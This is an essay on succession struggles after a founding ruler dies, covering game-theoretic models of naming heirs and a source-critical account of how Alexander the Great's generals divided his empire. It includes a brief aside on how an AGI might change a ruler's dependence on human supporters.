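# Succession struggles after the death or removal of a founding ruler

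## What makes replacing a founding ruler so hard?

A succession struggle is a fight over who will govern after a ruler dies or loses office. It happens when several people want the post, have the support of armed men or officials, and recognise no procedure for choosing between them. The empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all broke up in such fights. An essay on OUPblog notes that Alexander's generals fought over his empire, while the founders' grandsons fought over the other two. The deaths of Stalin in 1953 and Mao in 1976 each led to the arrest of senior Communist Party leaders within months.

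Regimes usually survive a dictator's death, though. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) summarises a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. How badly a succession goes has a good deal to do with how much the state has come to depend on one person.

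### Rulers, coalitions and regimes

An autocracy is a state whose people can neither choose their ruler nor remove him in free elections. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) similarly defines a non-democracy as a state whose population has no regular chance to replace the government by voting. Autocracies include hereditary kingdoms, one-party states, military juntas and many countries that hold elections the ruler cannot lose. The ruler is whoever governs, whatever his title. Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, but *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) counts Vladimir Putin as the country's leader for those years too.

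Even a powerful ruler needs other people to collect taxes and arrest rivals. The commanders, officials and relatives whose support keeps him in power make up his ruling coalition, and they are also the people best placed to remove him. The political scientist Milan Svolik, cited by Egorov and Sonin, counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1945 and 2002, 205 of them in coups.

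The choice of successor matters a great deal to members of the ruling coalition. Medieval magnates could lose everything if the wrong candidate took the throne, and a general or secret-police chief today faces much the same risk. A candidate can promise his rivals that they will be safe under him, but no court can make him keep that promise once he is in charge.

Egorov and Sonin model succession struggles as a series of rounds. In each round an incumbent faces a challenger and wins with some fixed probability, and the winner then decides whether to execute the loser or spare him. Execution leaves the winner unchallenged in the next round, while a loser who is spared challenges again. Despite this advantage to killing, the model has a stable pattern in which every winner spares the loser, and the same two rivals swap power for as long as they both live. In the other stable pattern, every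 winner kills. Reputation sustains the peaceful pattern because a ruler who has killed can expect less mercy when he loses, since anyone who spares him risks being killed if he returns to power. The model is theoretical, but it suggests why a founder's lieutenants, who have often watched him dispose of his rivals, find it so hard to trust one another after he is gone.

A regime is a ruling group together with its rules for choosing leaders, and is distinct from the ruler himself. *New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, traces 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and defines a regime by the rules that fix which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing leaders and policy. Many of these rules are unwritten. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, the presidency should have passed to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution.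 The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took it instead, and an analysis on Good Authority called Karimov's passing "remarkably unremarkable".

A founding ruler is a person who created a regime or remade it around himself, so that its offices and loyalties depend on him. Genghis Khan and Mao are fairly clear examples. Stalin took over the state that Lenin had built, and Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989 to 2026, took over Ruhollah Khomeini's Islamic Republic. Stalin still qualifies because he remade the state around himself over 26 years in office, making every important post in the party, army and police depend on his favour.

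Khamenei fits the description of a founding ruler less closely. Geddes and colleagues treat him and Khomeini as two leaders of one regime, whose basic rules stayed the same under both. The succession to Khamenei is useful partly because the top office had already changed hands once. It is also very recent, and an outside attack caused it without warning after he had ruled for more than 36 years.

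### What can outlive a ruler

Whether a ruler's order "survived" him can mean three different things: whether his regime lasted, whether his family or designated heir (the person he publicly named to succeed him) kept power, and whether those who governed after him kept pursuing his aims.

A regime often outlasts its founder's reputation or his family's power. Stalin's party ruled for another 38 years after he died, but Nikita Khrushchev denounced him before a party congress within three years of his death. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev stepped down as president in March 2019 after 29 years, chose Kassym-Jomart Tokayev to follow him, and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount, Tokayev used the mass protests of January 2022 to force Nazarbayev off the council. He also arrested powerful Nazarbayev allies, including the intelligence chief,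 while the rest of the elite rushed to declare their loyalty. Tokayev and the regime survived, but Nazarbayev's family lost its position.

In Iran, the survival of the regime, the family's hold on power and the late leader's aims are all in question. A US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later. The regime is still in place, and on paper the family still holds power. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile from June 2026, describes a dozen written messages that repeat his father's confrontational line.

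It is harder to tell how much power the son has, because he has not appeared in public since the strike. He missed even his father's main funeral ceremonies, according to Hafezi and McDowall (2026) in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games* that the son is consolidating control, and points to his choice of Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, to run the Supreme National Security Council. The head of the CIA has suggested instead that the Guards may hold the real power and could oust the new leader, as Stephen N R (2026) reports in *‘They are calling the shots’*. Azizi is judging from appointments, and the CIA serves a government in open conflict with Iran, so neither opinion is strong evidence of who holds power.

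Aims are the hardest of the three to measure. Geddes and colleagues record when each regime began and ended, how it fell, and how violent the fall was, but not whether a new ruler shared his predecessor's aims. Regimes could therefore have a high survival rate even if a dead ruler's aims were forgotten within a year.

### Ways out of office

A ruler can leave by natural death, assassination, coup, revolt, foreign attack or resignation. In a coup, soldiers or other members of the elite remove him without a mass movement, whereas a revolt starts with crowds. The two can be hard to tell apart because security forces often complete a revolt, by refusing to protect the ruler or by stepping in once large protests are under way. Resignation can be only partial, as Nazarbayev's was.

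How a ruler leaves office depends heavily on how long he has held power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied non-monarchs in the post-Cold War period who had ruled for at least 20 years. Of these, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to revolts and only 10 percent fell to coups. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40 percent died in office, rising to 50 percent for those aged 65 or over. Svolik's total of 205 coups is not directly comparable, since it excludes natural deaths and includes the Cold War decades. But the low share of coups fits his finding that the longer a ruler stays, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him.

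An entrenched founder will probably die in office, which makes replacing him difficult. A coup leader has usually assembled his backers before taking power, but a natural death opens the job to every contender at once, at a time nobody chose. The founder may also have spent years preventing any lieutenant from building a following. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe Putin as having spent 22 years ensuring that no viable alternative to him existed. Most such rulers also avoid naming an heir because anyone strong enough to succeed them could seize power early, which is known as the crown-prince problem.

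A regime that loses its ruler can survive, give way to a new autocracy, or move toward democracy, and Geddes and colleagues give an example of each. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, Egypt's regime survived under Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle. The Iranian revolution of 1979 drove out the shah and replaced his autocracy with one led by the clergy. When Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, members of the elite that had supported him helped move the country toward democracy.

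After the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime. More than half of those collapses produced another autocracy, so fewer than one in four leadership changes ended in democracy. Some of the collapses would be easy to miss from outside. Geddes and colleagues count a new regime when a junta drawn from one ethnic group ousts one drawn from another, because the new rulers represent different interests.

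Some regimes survive the loss of their founder and others collapse. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections when newly independent. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, handed over to Ali Hassan Mwinyi in 1985, and the same party has governed ever since, with four peaceful changes of leader by Meng's count. Guinea's founder, Ahmed Sékou Touré, died in 1984, and army officers overthrew his regime about a week later. Having a party and a legislature therefore cannot be enough for a regime to outlast its founder.

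### Why prestige does not pass to an office by itself

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of what is missing. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept a ruler's right to command. Under legal authority, they obey a body of rules, and obey an official only as far as the rules empower him. Under traditional authority, they obey the person who holds a position that custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular individual because they believe he has exceptional powers or qualities, whether or not he does. They need continuing evidence to keep believing this, so a war leader who keeps losing will probably lose his charisma too.

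A charismatic leader picks his staff for qualities he sees in them, without regard to training or rank. They have no careers, no defined areas of responsibility and no hierarchy, and he steps in wherever he thinks they are falling short. This can work well enough while he lives, but after his death his followers have no rule for who may appoint whom, least of all to the top job. If two people claim charismatic authority, Weber thought only a contest between them could settle the matter, since only one can be in the right.

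The followers have strong reasons to keep the enterprise going all the same. They believe in it and they live off it, the leader's administrators most of all. So they try to turn a personal bond into a permanent arrangement, a process Weber called the routinization of charisma. Weber listed six ways of settling the succession:

- The followers search for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama.
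- They consult an oracle, draw lots or use some other technique of revelation.
- The leader names his own successor, and the followers recognise him.
- The leader's staff names the successor, and the community recognises him. Weber's main example is the early election of bishops and popes.
- A relative inherits, on the theory that charisma runs in the blood.
- A ritual such as anointing or coronation transfers it.

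Each of these changes why people obey. A conqueror's son rules because he is the son, and may have no personal charisma. Ritual changes the reason most, because the powers come to belong to the office, whoever holds it. Weber called this the charisma of office. European monarchy developed it over several centuries. The essay on OUPblog connects the cry "the king is dead, long live the king" with the idea, traced by the historian Ernst Kantorowicz, that the king had a political body that did not die with his natural one.

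A founder's heirs must quickly persuade the ruling coalition that an office, a bloodline or the founder's choice is a good enough reason to obey, and they have no earlier handover to point to. Heredity alone does not determine which son inherits, and the Ottoman house dealt with this by eliminating the other candidates. According to Weber, primogeniture (inheritance by the eldest child, usually the eldest son) became universal only in medieval Europe and Japan. The founder's old companions also make succession harder, because they remember their own closeness to him. Weber thought such personal claims typically conflicted with claims based on birth or office.

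Weber's three types of legitimate authority are deliberate simplifications, and he acknowledged that pure examples are rare in history. People also obey out of fear, habit and self-interest, which probably explain more about Stalin's last years than devotion does. Weber even allowed that a ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects might drop all pretence of legitimacy towards the population. But the guards still need some reason to follow him, and that reason may disappear when he dies.

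Every ruler so far has depended on people like these guards, who could choose a new master. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, might change that, because it could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or owners intended. A ruler with an aligned AGI would need far fewer human supporters while he lived, and the machines might go on carrying out his wishes after his death. It is unclear whether his lieutenants would then have nothing to fight over, or would fight for control of the machines, which would be worth more than any throne.

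## Why do rulers hesitate to name an heir?

Generals and ministers who serve an ageing ruler work partly for rewards they expect to receive after the ruler's death. If there is no heir, nobody can promise them those rewards. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) call this the coordination problem in *Delivering Stability*. Supporters who cannot agree in advance on the next ruler expect a fight and prepare for it while the current ruler is still alive. Some look for a new patron. The boldest may try a coup, since a man who has just seized power is an obvious choice for everyone else to support. Rush argues in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the coming succession crisis affects a dictator's rule long before it begins.

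Naming an heir reassures a ruler's supporters, but it also gives them someone to rally round while the ruler is still alive. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown-prince problem in 1952. As Kokkonen and Sundell report his argument, it involves a ruler, a possible heir and the rest of the elite, and the ruler is in danger whether or not he names the heir.

In his 1987 book *Autocracy*, the economist Gordon Tullock wrote that dictators presumably hope their countries will do well after they die, but he thought most care more about not being assassinated. *Successor's Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) quotes his reasoning that a formally anointed heir has a strong motive for killing the dictator and "reasonable security that he will get away with it". This is presumably because the officials who would have to punish the murder would by then be working for the murderer.

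Elizabeth I of England gave much the same reason for refusing to name a successor. According to OUPblog, she told the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked their present government and had "their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed".

### What a coup is worth to the heir

To illustrate Tullock's point, suppose an heir values the throne at 100 and a failed coup at −50. If a coup succeeds half the time, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. If he values being passed over at 0, the expected value of waiting is 100 times his chance of inheriting peacefully. So he attempts a coup if that chance is below 25 percent, and most heirs would wait.

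Now suppose the ruler prepares the heir to rule by giving him troops to command and letting him appoint officials, and this raises the chance of a successful coup to 80 percent. The coup is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so the heir attempts it if his chance of inheriting peacefully is below 70 percent. He is no more ambitious than before, but the preparation that would help him hold the throne later also helps him take it now. The same difficulty arises whenever an autocrat shares power. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, shows that a ruler may refuse to share it for this reason even when refusing sets off a revolt.

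An heir's age strongly affects whether he waits to inherit or attempts a coup. Suppose any heir who outlives the ruler has a 90 percent chance of still being the heir when the ruler dies. A son thirty years younger than the ruler will almost certainly outlive him, so his chance of inheriting is close to 90 percent, and he waits even if a coup has an 80 percent chance of success. A minister of the ruler's age is about as likely to die before the ruler as after him, so his chance of inheriting is only about 45 percent. He waits if a coup has a 50 percent chance of success but attempts one if the chance is 80 percent.

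The minister would also be old when he came to the throne. If that halves the throne's value to him, waiting is worth only 22.5, and he strikes even with a 50 percent chance of success. The son also loses years on the throne by waiting, but he has more left. If waiting lowers the throne's value to him by more than about 22 percent, he too should strike with an 80 percent chance of success.

Tullock concluded that hereditary succession is safer for the ruler because a son does best to wait for his father to die. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *The Constitutional Economics of Autocratic Succession* (2000) and work by Kokkonen and Sundell both found that monarchs were overthrown less often where the throne passed automatically to an heir.

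So far the example has assumed that an heir who never inherits loses nothing, which is generous. Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, identifies 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost their titles. Either the monarch who dismissed them or the next one executed 21 of them. If being passed over costs the heir 50, the same as a failed coup, he has much less reason to be patient:

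| Odds that a coup succeeds | Value of the coup | He strikes if his chance of inheriting is below (being passed over costs 0) | He strikes if his chance of inheriting is below (being passed over costs 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25 | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 70 | 70% | 80% |

If a failed coup and a failed claim carry equal penalties, the heir should attempt a coup whenever it is more likely to succeed than his claim. He might do this even if he doesn't want the throne early, only because he expects to lose his title.

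### How mistrust grows during a reign

Zhou builds a dynamic game around this fear. It has two players, a ruler and a candidate heir, and the heir's power relative to the ruler's starts somewhere between 0 and 1. Call this power S. Each period has four stages:

1. If there is no heir, the ruler decides whether to name the candidate. The ruler may then die, with a probability that rises every period. If he dies without an heir, the regime falls into chaos or collapses. If he has one, the heir takes the throne with probability S + w (or 1, if the sum is greater), where w is the protection that law and custom give him.
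2. If the ruler lives, the heir tries to increase his power, either by a lot or by a little.
3. The heir decides whether to challenge the ruler. A challenge succeeds with probability S.
4. If the heir stays loyal, the ruler decides whether to strip him of the title.

The heir wins a large prize if he gets the throne and incurs a penalty if he loses his title or fails to take power. The ruler receives an income for each period in office. He also gets a bonus if the heir succeeds him peacefully, which represents his concern for the regime or his legacy, and incurs a penalty if the heir overthrows him.

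In equilibrium, the ruler tolerates the heir until the heir's power passes a threshold, then dismisses him. A weak heir can safely gather power as fast as possible. Once he is strong enough to attract the ruler's attention but too weak to win a fight, he does better to keep a low profile. If he nears the point of conflict anyway, he expects a fight and goes back to building power quickly.

The relationship therefore tends to pass through three phases. In the early years, which Zhou calls the honeymoon, the heir is too weak to be a threat. Mutual suspicion follows if the ruler stays healthy for long enough. When the ruler is close to death, he no longer wants to dismiss the heir, because he would protect very little future income and lose the legacy. Conflict is most likely in the second phase, which the pair may skip if the ruler's health fails quickly.

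Officials gather around the next ruler whether or not he encourages them, so even a cautious heir gains some minimum amount of power each period. If that minimum is 0.1, on a scale where a challenge is certain to succeed at 1, he reaches that level within ten periods. This gives the ruler a reason to delay naming anyone, and to delay longer if the candidate is already powerful, but a ruler who delays too long may die without an heir.

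Stronger legal protection for the heir usually reduces the mutual fear. In imperial China, the son of an empress had priority over his half-brothers. Zhou finds that rulers took an average of 1.56 years to appoint a crown prince who was an empress's son, and 3.56 years to appoint one who was not. Conflict followed in 8.7 percent of cases when the crown prince was an empress's son and 20.1 percent when he was not. These results fit the model, but they are simple comparisons, and an empress's son may also have had more powerful relatives to protect him.

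A fixed order of succession can backfire, though, because it may force a healthy ruler to accept an heir who is already strong. Saudi Arabia's throne passed for decades between sons of its founder, Ibn Saud, so kings and their heirs were often close in age. When King Salman took the throne in 2015, he inherited a crown prince, Muqrin, whom he soon removed. Within about two years he had also replaced the next crown prince, Mohammed bin Nayef, with his own 31-year-old son.

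### Can an heir protect the ruler?

Konrad and Mui (2017), in *The prince—or better no prince?*, include the ruler's other enemies, whom Zhou's game leaves out, and find that an heir can be useful even to a ruler who cares only about staying in power. Lee (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, describes the players in their game as a ruler, a prince and a duke. The ruler decides whether to appoint the prince as heir. An appointed prince is better placed than the duke to overthrow the ruler, which Konrad and Mui call the elevated threat effect. But he will also help the ruler fight off the duke, because he does not want someone else to take the throne he expects to inherit. Konrad and Mui call this the barrier effect. If it is large enough, appointing an heir lets the ruler keep a larger share of the income from ruling.

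The result assumes that the prince and the duke never join forces. Lee's undergraduate honours thesis models a case in which they can. The ruler may appoint either of two elite figures or neither, and an appointment transfers some of his power to the man he chooses. Both men then decide at the same time whether to attempt a coup. The one passed over now has worse prospects and faces a weaker ruler, so he has more reason to act before his rival is established. If everyone is purely self-interested, an appointment helps the ruler only when it transfers a trivial amount of power.

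Appointing an heir makes more sense in Lee's model if it creates loyalty. Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, and Daniel arap Moi came from rival ethnic factions, but they worked closely together once Moi was the successor, and Kenyatta helped Moi despite resistance from Kenyatta's own group. Even a disloyal heir may be of some use to the ruler, because other plotters cannot be sure whether he is loyal and might not dare to approach him in case he reports them.

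These models disagree mainly about what the heir would do if someone else attacked the ruler. This is hard to settle from history because the people involved have good reason to hide their intentions. Lee's count of how often rulers name an heir is more informative. Between 1966 and 2023, authoritarian regimes had formal successors only about 21 percent of the time. If naming an heir reliably made rulers safer, we would expect many more of them to do it.

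### Backing the winner

A succession is also a coordination game among the supporters, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose an army commander must choose between two candidates, A and B. A would keep him in a post worth 10, B would promote him to one worth 14, and he would get nothing if he backed the loser.

A commander choosing between two rivals for the succession, A and B, would prefer B to win. Backing the winner is worth 10 to him if A wins and 14 if B wins, and backing the loser is worth nothing. If he thinks A has a 60 percent chance, backing A is worth 6 and backing B only 5.6, so he supports A. If B's chance rises from 40 to 45 percent, backing B becomes worth 6.3 and backing A falls to 5.5. He then switches sides, which gives the next commander a reason to switch as well. Everyone backing A and everyone backing B are both stable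 outcomes, and a rumour or a well-timed arrest could decide which one happens.

An announced heir helps the succession because supporters expect one another to back him. But the same kind of expectation can bring down the ruler while he is still alive. If his commanders come to believe that the heir would win a confrontation, they have good reason to desert the ruler, however fond of him they are. Marovic (2022) points out that an heir also becomes a second judge of disputes. A faction that loses an argument before the dictator can turn to the heir, hoping he will reverse the decision later.

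It is less clear how much danger a ruler faces without an heir. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that uncertainty about the succession tempts supporters to move against him early. Lee objects that a coup leader is just as likely as any other new ruler to purge the people who helped him. A minister who fears losing his position when the ruler dies might therefore do better to keep collecting his rewards while the ruler lasts. If Lee is right, supporters cannot credibly threaten a ruler who refuses to name an heir, so refusing is fairly safe for him personally.

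### Ways of putting off the choice

Some rulers keep several possible heirs and let them compete, so that no candidate can assume he will inherit and supporters cannot safely back any one of them. But Zhou finds that a ruler with a replacement available is less willing to tolerate a powerful heir, which makes conflict between them more likely. Among Chinese crown princes, 13.1 percent of those with five or fewer brothers came into conflict with the emperor, compared with 30 percent of those with more than ten.

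After the ruler's death, rival heirs each have followers and some hope of winning, which makes it especially hard to coordinate on one successor. *The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2005) predicts more killing when there are few possible contenders, as in a ruling family. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed III reportedly had nineteen of his brothers killed.

Choosing a weak heir makes the ruler safer at the heir's expense. In Zhou's model, an heir with power of 0.2 and legal protection worth 0.3 has only an even chance of taking the throne when the ruler dies. *The successor's dilemma in China's single party political system* (2011) describes the same trade-off, in which an heir who does too well threatens the autocrat, while one who does badly may fall after the autocrat dies and take the autocrat's legacy with him. Naming an heir very late has a similar effect. Hugo Chávez chose Nicolás Maduro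 as his successor in Venezuela shortly before dying in 2013, and Maduro only narrowly won the presidential election that followed.

A young heir may choose to look weak. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. The prince was more than forty years younger than Franco, promised to preserve the regime and made no attempt to take power early, but Franco had no way to check what he planned to do once in power. After Franco died in office in 1975, Juan Carlos moved Spain quickly to democracy.

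Rotation means replacing heirs before they become dangerous. Mao discarded two of them, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. After each dismissal, the next heir can see that his title gives him little security, so he has more reason to build his own following. The political scientist Lowell Dittmer, quoted by Li and colleagues, observed that a favourite without a following will fall when his patron does, but that the patron tends to see any attempt to build one as betrayal. A ruler who changes his mind can also leave competing claims behind. Kokkonen and Sundell trace the Norman invasion of England in 1066 to doubt about whom the dead king had chosen.

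A ruler's simplest policy is to name nobody. Taylor (2001), in *The problem of succession*, argues that a self-interested ruler will do this and rely on an unspoken rule that longevity confers legitimacy. Most rulers do name nobody, and according to OUPblog many dictatorships do not outlive their first leader as a result. The high survival rate that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found can be consistent with this, because it covers only the year after a death and includes regimes that had already survived a change of leader. A regime also counts as intact if the lieutenants arrest or kill one another and the winner keeps the old system.

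## How did Alexander's generals break up his empire?

Alexander the Great died at Babylon in June 323 BC, aged 32, without a designated heir. He had inherited Macedon, a kingdom in northern Greece, and in little more than a decade had conquered the Persian Empire and marched on into India. Macedonian custom kept the throne in his family, but nobody in the family could rule. His half-brother Arrhidaeus was an adult but had a mental disability that left him unable to govern. His wife Roxane was six months pregnant, and his son by another woman, Barsine, was still a child. The generals commanded the troops but had no claim to the throne themselves, so for as long as the family lasted, they and the royal claimants depended on each other.

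Most of the story comes from Diodorus of Sicily, a Greek historian who wrote more than two centuries later. Landucci Gattinoni (2011), in *Diodorus 18. 39.1–7 and Antipatros's Settlement at Triparadeisos*, describes books 18 to 20 of Diodorus's history as the fullest continuous record of the years 323 to 302. The introduction to *Diodorus of Sicily* (1984), a translation of book 18 and much of book 19, traces most of this account to a lost history by Hieronymus of Cardia. Hieronymus saw many of the events, but he served two of the contenders, Eumenes and then Antigonus, and was hardly neutral. Diodorus's praise of a third contender, Ptolemy, comes from a different writer, who favoured him.

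### The bargain at Babylon

According to Diodorus, Alexander's friends asked the dying king to whom he was leaving his kingdom. He answered "to the best man", and predicted that his friends would fight a great contest as his funeral games. Diodorus presents the story as proof that souls foresee the future at death, but the prophecy fits later events suspiciously well. Arrian and Plutarch, two later Greek writers, cite royal diaries in which Alexander had already lost the power of speech. They also leave out the famous scene in which he hands his signet ring to Perdiccas, his senior officer in Babylon.

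Perdiccas acted as if he had authority to manage the succession. *Curtius Rufus on the election of Arrhidaeus* gives the Roman historian's account of what he did, which is the fullest. Perdiccas laid the ring on Alexander's throne, beside the crown and robe, and asked the officers to choose one or more leaders until Roxane's child came of age. Nearchus proposed Barsine's son, and the soldiers beat their spears on their shields in protest. Ptolemy opposed any king whose mother was a captive, and suggested that Alexander's advisers meet before the empty throne and decide matters by majority vote. Another officer argued that the ring made Perdiccas the heir, and the crowd called on Perdiccas to pick it up. He hesitated, hoping they would press him harder, and lost his chance.

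Curtius probably composed these speeches himself, as ancient historians often did. But everyone agrees on what happened next. The infantry acclaimed Arrhidaeus, Philip's son and the only adult male of the family, and an officer called Meleager made himself their leader. The cavalry and most senior commanders left the city and prepared for war. It isn't clear who first chose force. In the 1984 edition, the cavalry's leaders initially decide to take up arms, but in Stronk's translation, *The Period of the Diadochs* (2017), they initially decide not to.

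The two sides compromised because the infantry had a king and the cavalry had nearly all the generals. Arrhidaeus would reign as Philip III and share the throne with Roxane's child if it was a boy. *Arrian's Events after Alexander (Photius' Excerpt)*, a Byzantine summary of a lost history, lists the posts. Antipater, who had governed Macedon in Alexander's absence, kept command in Europe. Craterus, who was in Cilicia with about 10,000 discharged veterans, would look after Arrhidaeus's kingdom, though it is unclear what this involved in practice. Perdiccas took a command that amounted to the regency, since the kings could not govern, and Meleager became his deputy.

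This bargain protected Meleager only while the infantry stayed together under arms. Perdiccas called a review of the army, seized the leaders of the revolt and executed them in front of the king, as if the king had ordered it. Diodorus counts thirty dead and Curtius three hundred. Perdiccas had Meleager killed soon afterwards. According to Arrian, everyone suspected Perdiccas from then on, and he suspected them too.

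Perdiccas, the regent, also gave out the provinces, called satrapies. Ptolemy received Egypt, Lysimachus Thrace, and Antigonus a large part of Asia Minor. Eumenes, a Greek who had been Alexander's secretary, got Cappadocia, which the Macedonians had not yet conquered. These men were officially governors who obeyed the king and Perdiccas, but each now had revenue and a place to raise soldiers far from the regent.

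### The last plans

Perdiccas had one more problem at Babylon. Alexander had left written plans, and Craterus was carrying some of them as orders. Diodorus lists the largest:

- a thousand warships for a campaign against Carthage and the western Mediterranean, with a road along the African coast to the Strait of Gibraltar;
- six temples at 1,500 talents each;
- a tomb for Philip to match the greatest pyramid in Egypt;
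- transfers of population between Asia and Europe, to unite the continents by intermarriage.

Perdiccas thought Alexander's plans were a waste of money but did not want to be the one to diminish Alexander's glory, so he read them to an assembly of the army. The soldiers applauded Alexander's name but voted not to carry out any of the plans.

Historians have long argued over whether the list is genuine. Strootman (2014), in *Men to Whose Rapacity Neither Sea Nor Mountain Sets a Limit*, suspects that the plans for world conquest were old Near Eastern slogans adapted for Greeks. Others suspect a later forgery, or think Perdiccas padded the list so that the soldiers would reject all of it, including Craterus's orders. The padding theory has the advantage of supplying a motive. If the vote took place, Alexander's aims lapsed almost at once, though every faction still claimed to act for his family.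 A king with an army might have forced the plans through, but neither of Alexander's successors could give orders of his own.

### Perdiccas and the body

A regent who held both kings could present any opponent as a rebel. Perdiccas tried to strengthen his position further by marriage. He had accepted a daughter of Antipater, which would have tied him to the commander in Europe, but decided to marry Alexander's sister Cleopatra instead. A son of that marriage would have had royal blood. Antigonus, whom Perdiccas had summoned to trial, fled to Macedon and persuaded Antipater and Craterus that the regent meant to destroy them all.

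Ptolemy meanwhile acquired Alexander's corpse. An officer also named Arrhidaeus had spent nearly two years building a golden funeral carriage drawn by 64 mules. Diodorus, in *The Library of History* (1947), describes Ptolemy marching to Syria with an army to honour the body and then deciding to keep it in Egypt. Arrian's account sounds more like a theft, because the officer set out against Perdiccas's wishes and one of Perdiccas's friends tried to stop him on the road. The sources disagree about whether the body was meant for the oracle of Ammon in the Egyptian desert or the royal tombs in Macedon. Burying a king was an heir's job, so Ptolemy gained some of the standing of an heir without claiming the throne. Diodorus adds that men came to Alexandria from all sides to enlist, even though the royal army was about to attack. Ptolemy's money may also have attracted them, and the passage probably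 comes from a writer who admired him.

Perdiccas invaded Egypt in 321 or 320 BC with the kings in his camp. He failed to storm a fort on the Nile, then tried to cross the river near Memphis. The first men across churned up the sandy riverbed, which deepened the ford, and more than 2,000 men drowned or were killed by crocodiles. About a hundred commanders, led by Peithon, the governor of Media, turned against Perdiccas, and a group of cavalrymen stabbed him to death in his tent. The next day Ptolemy came to the camp with food for the army. According to Diodorus, Ptolemy could have taken the regency himself but gave it to Peithon and the officer who had brought him Alexander's body.

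News then arrived that Eumenes, fighting for Perdiccas in Asia Minor, had defeated and killed Craterus. Diodorus thought that nobody would have dared to harm Perdiccas if the news had come two days earlier. But his account is inconsistent, because a few chapters earlier he has Perdiccas hear of Eumenes's victory and take heart from it. The editor thinks Diodorus probably confused two sources.

### From Triparadeisus to the empty throne

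At Triparadeisus, in Syria, Philip's young wife Eurydice, a granddaughter of Philip II, won over so many soldiers that the new regents, Peithon and his colleague, resigned. The army elected Antipater regent, then nearly killed him when he admitted that he had no money for the soldiers' back pay. Antigonus and another officer, Seleucus, risked their lives to rescue him.

Antipater divided the provinces again. Seleucus received Babylonia, and the man who had led the attack on Perdiccas received Susiana, in south-western Iran. Ptolemy kept Egypt because nobody could remove him. Antigonus took command of the royal army in Asia to defeat Eumenes, and Antipater made his own son Cassander second-in-command to watch Antigonus. Antipater took the kings back to Macedon, crossing the Hellespont by night to escape soldiers who still wanted their pay. The settlement left the kings in Europe and the largest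 army in Asia, connected only by the authority of the elderly Antipater.

When Antipater died in 319, he left the regency to Polyperchon, one of the oldest veterans of Alexander's campaigns, and made his son Cassander second in rank. *Diodorus on the death of Antipater* gives Polyperchon's age and the respect Macedonians had for him as his qualifications. Cassander was furious that his father's power had gone outside the family. He organised a hunt lasting several days to hide his preparations and wrote to Ptolemy for a fleet. Antipater may have acted on principle, since a regency that passed from father to son would have looked very like a new dynasty, but Polyperchon was a poor choice. Wheatley calls him indecisive, unlucky and "more than a little incompetent". Antigonus, who now had 60,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry, decided to ignore both the kings and their guardian.

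Polyperchon turned to Eumenes to stop Antigonus. He wrote in the kings' names, offering Eumenes the supreme command in Asia, 500 talents and the services of the Silver Shields, 3,000 of Alexander's toughest veterans. But Eumenes was a Greek, and a Macedonian army had condemned him to death after Craterus was killed. The Silver Shields' commanders disliked serving under him. In his life of Eumenes (Perseids text, 1919), Plutarch describes them as unable to lead and unwilling to follow.

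Eumenes refused the money and said he had dreamed that Alexander was alive, presiding over a council and giving orders. So the commanders set up a golden throne in a splendid tent, with Alexander's diadem, sceptre and armour on it. Each day they burned incense to him as to a god, then sat down as equals and made decisions in his name. This meant that nobody had to take orders from Eumenes, though he seems to have got his way. Ptolemy had proposed a similar arrangement at Babylon.

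Antigonus soon sent agents to bribe the two commanders of the Silver Shields, and one of them, Teutamus, was ready to betray Eumenes. The other, Antigenes, talked him out of it without appealing to the throne. He argued that Antigonus would take their provinces once he was strong enough, whereas Eumenes, as a foreigner, would always need them. This weakness made Eumenes's promises believable. The alliance lasted until the winter of 317–316, when Antigonus captured the Silver Shields' baggage in battle, along with their families and life savings. They handed Eumenes over to get them back, and Antigonus executed both Eumenes and Antigenes.

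### The end of the family and the new kings

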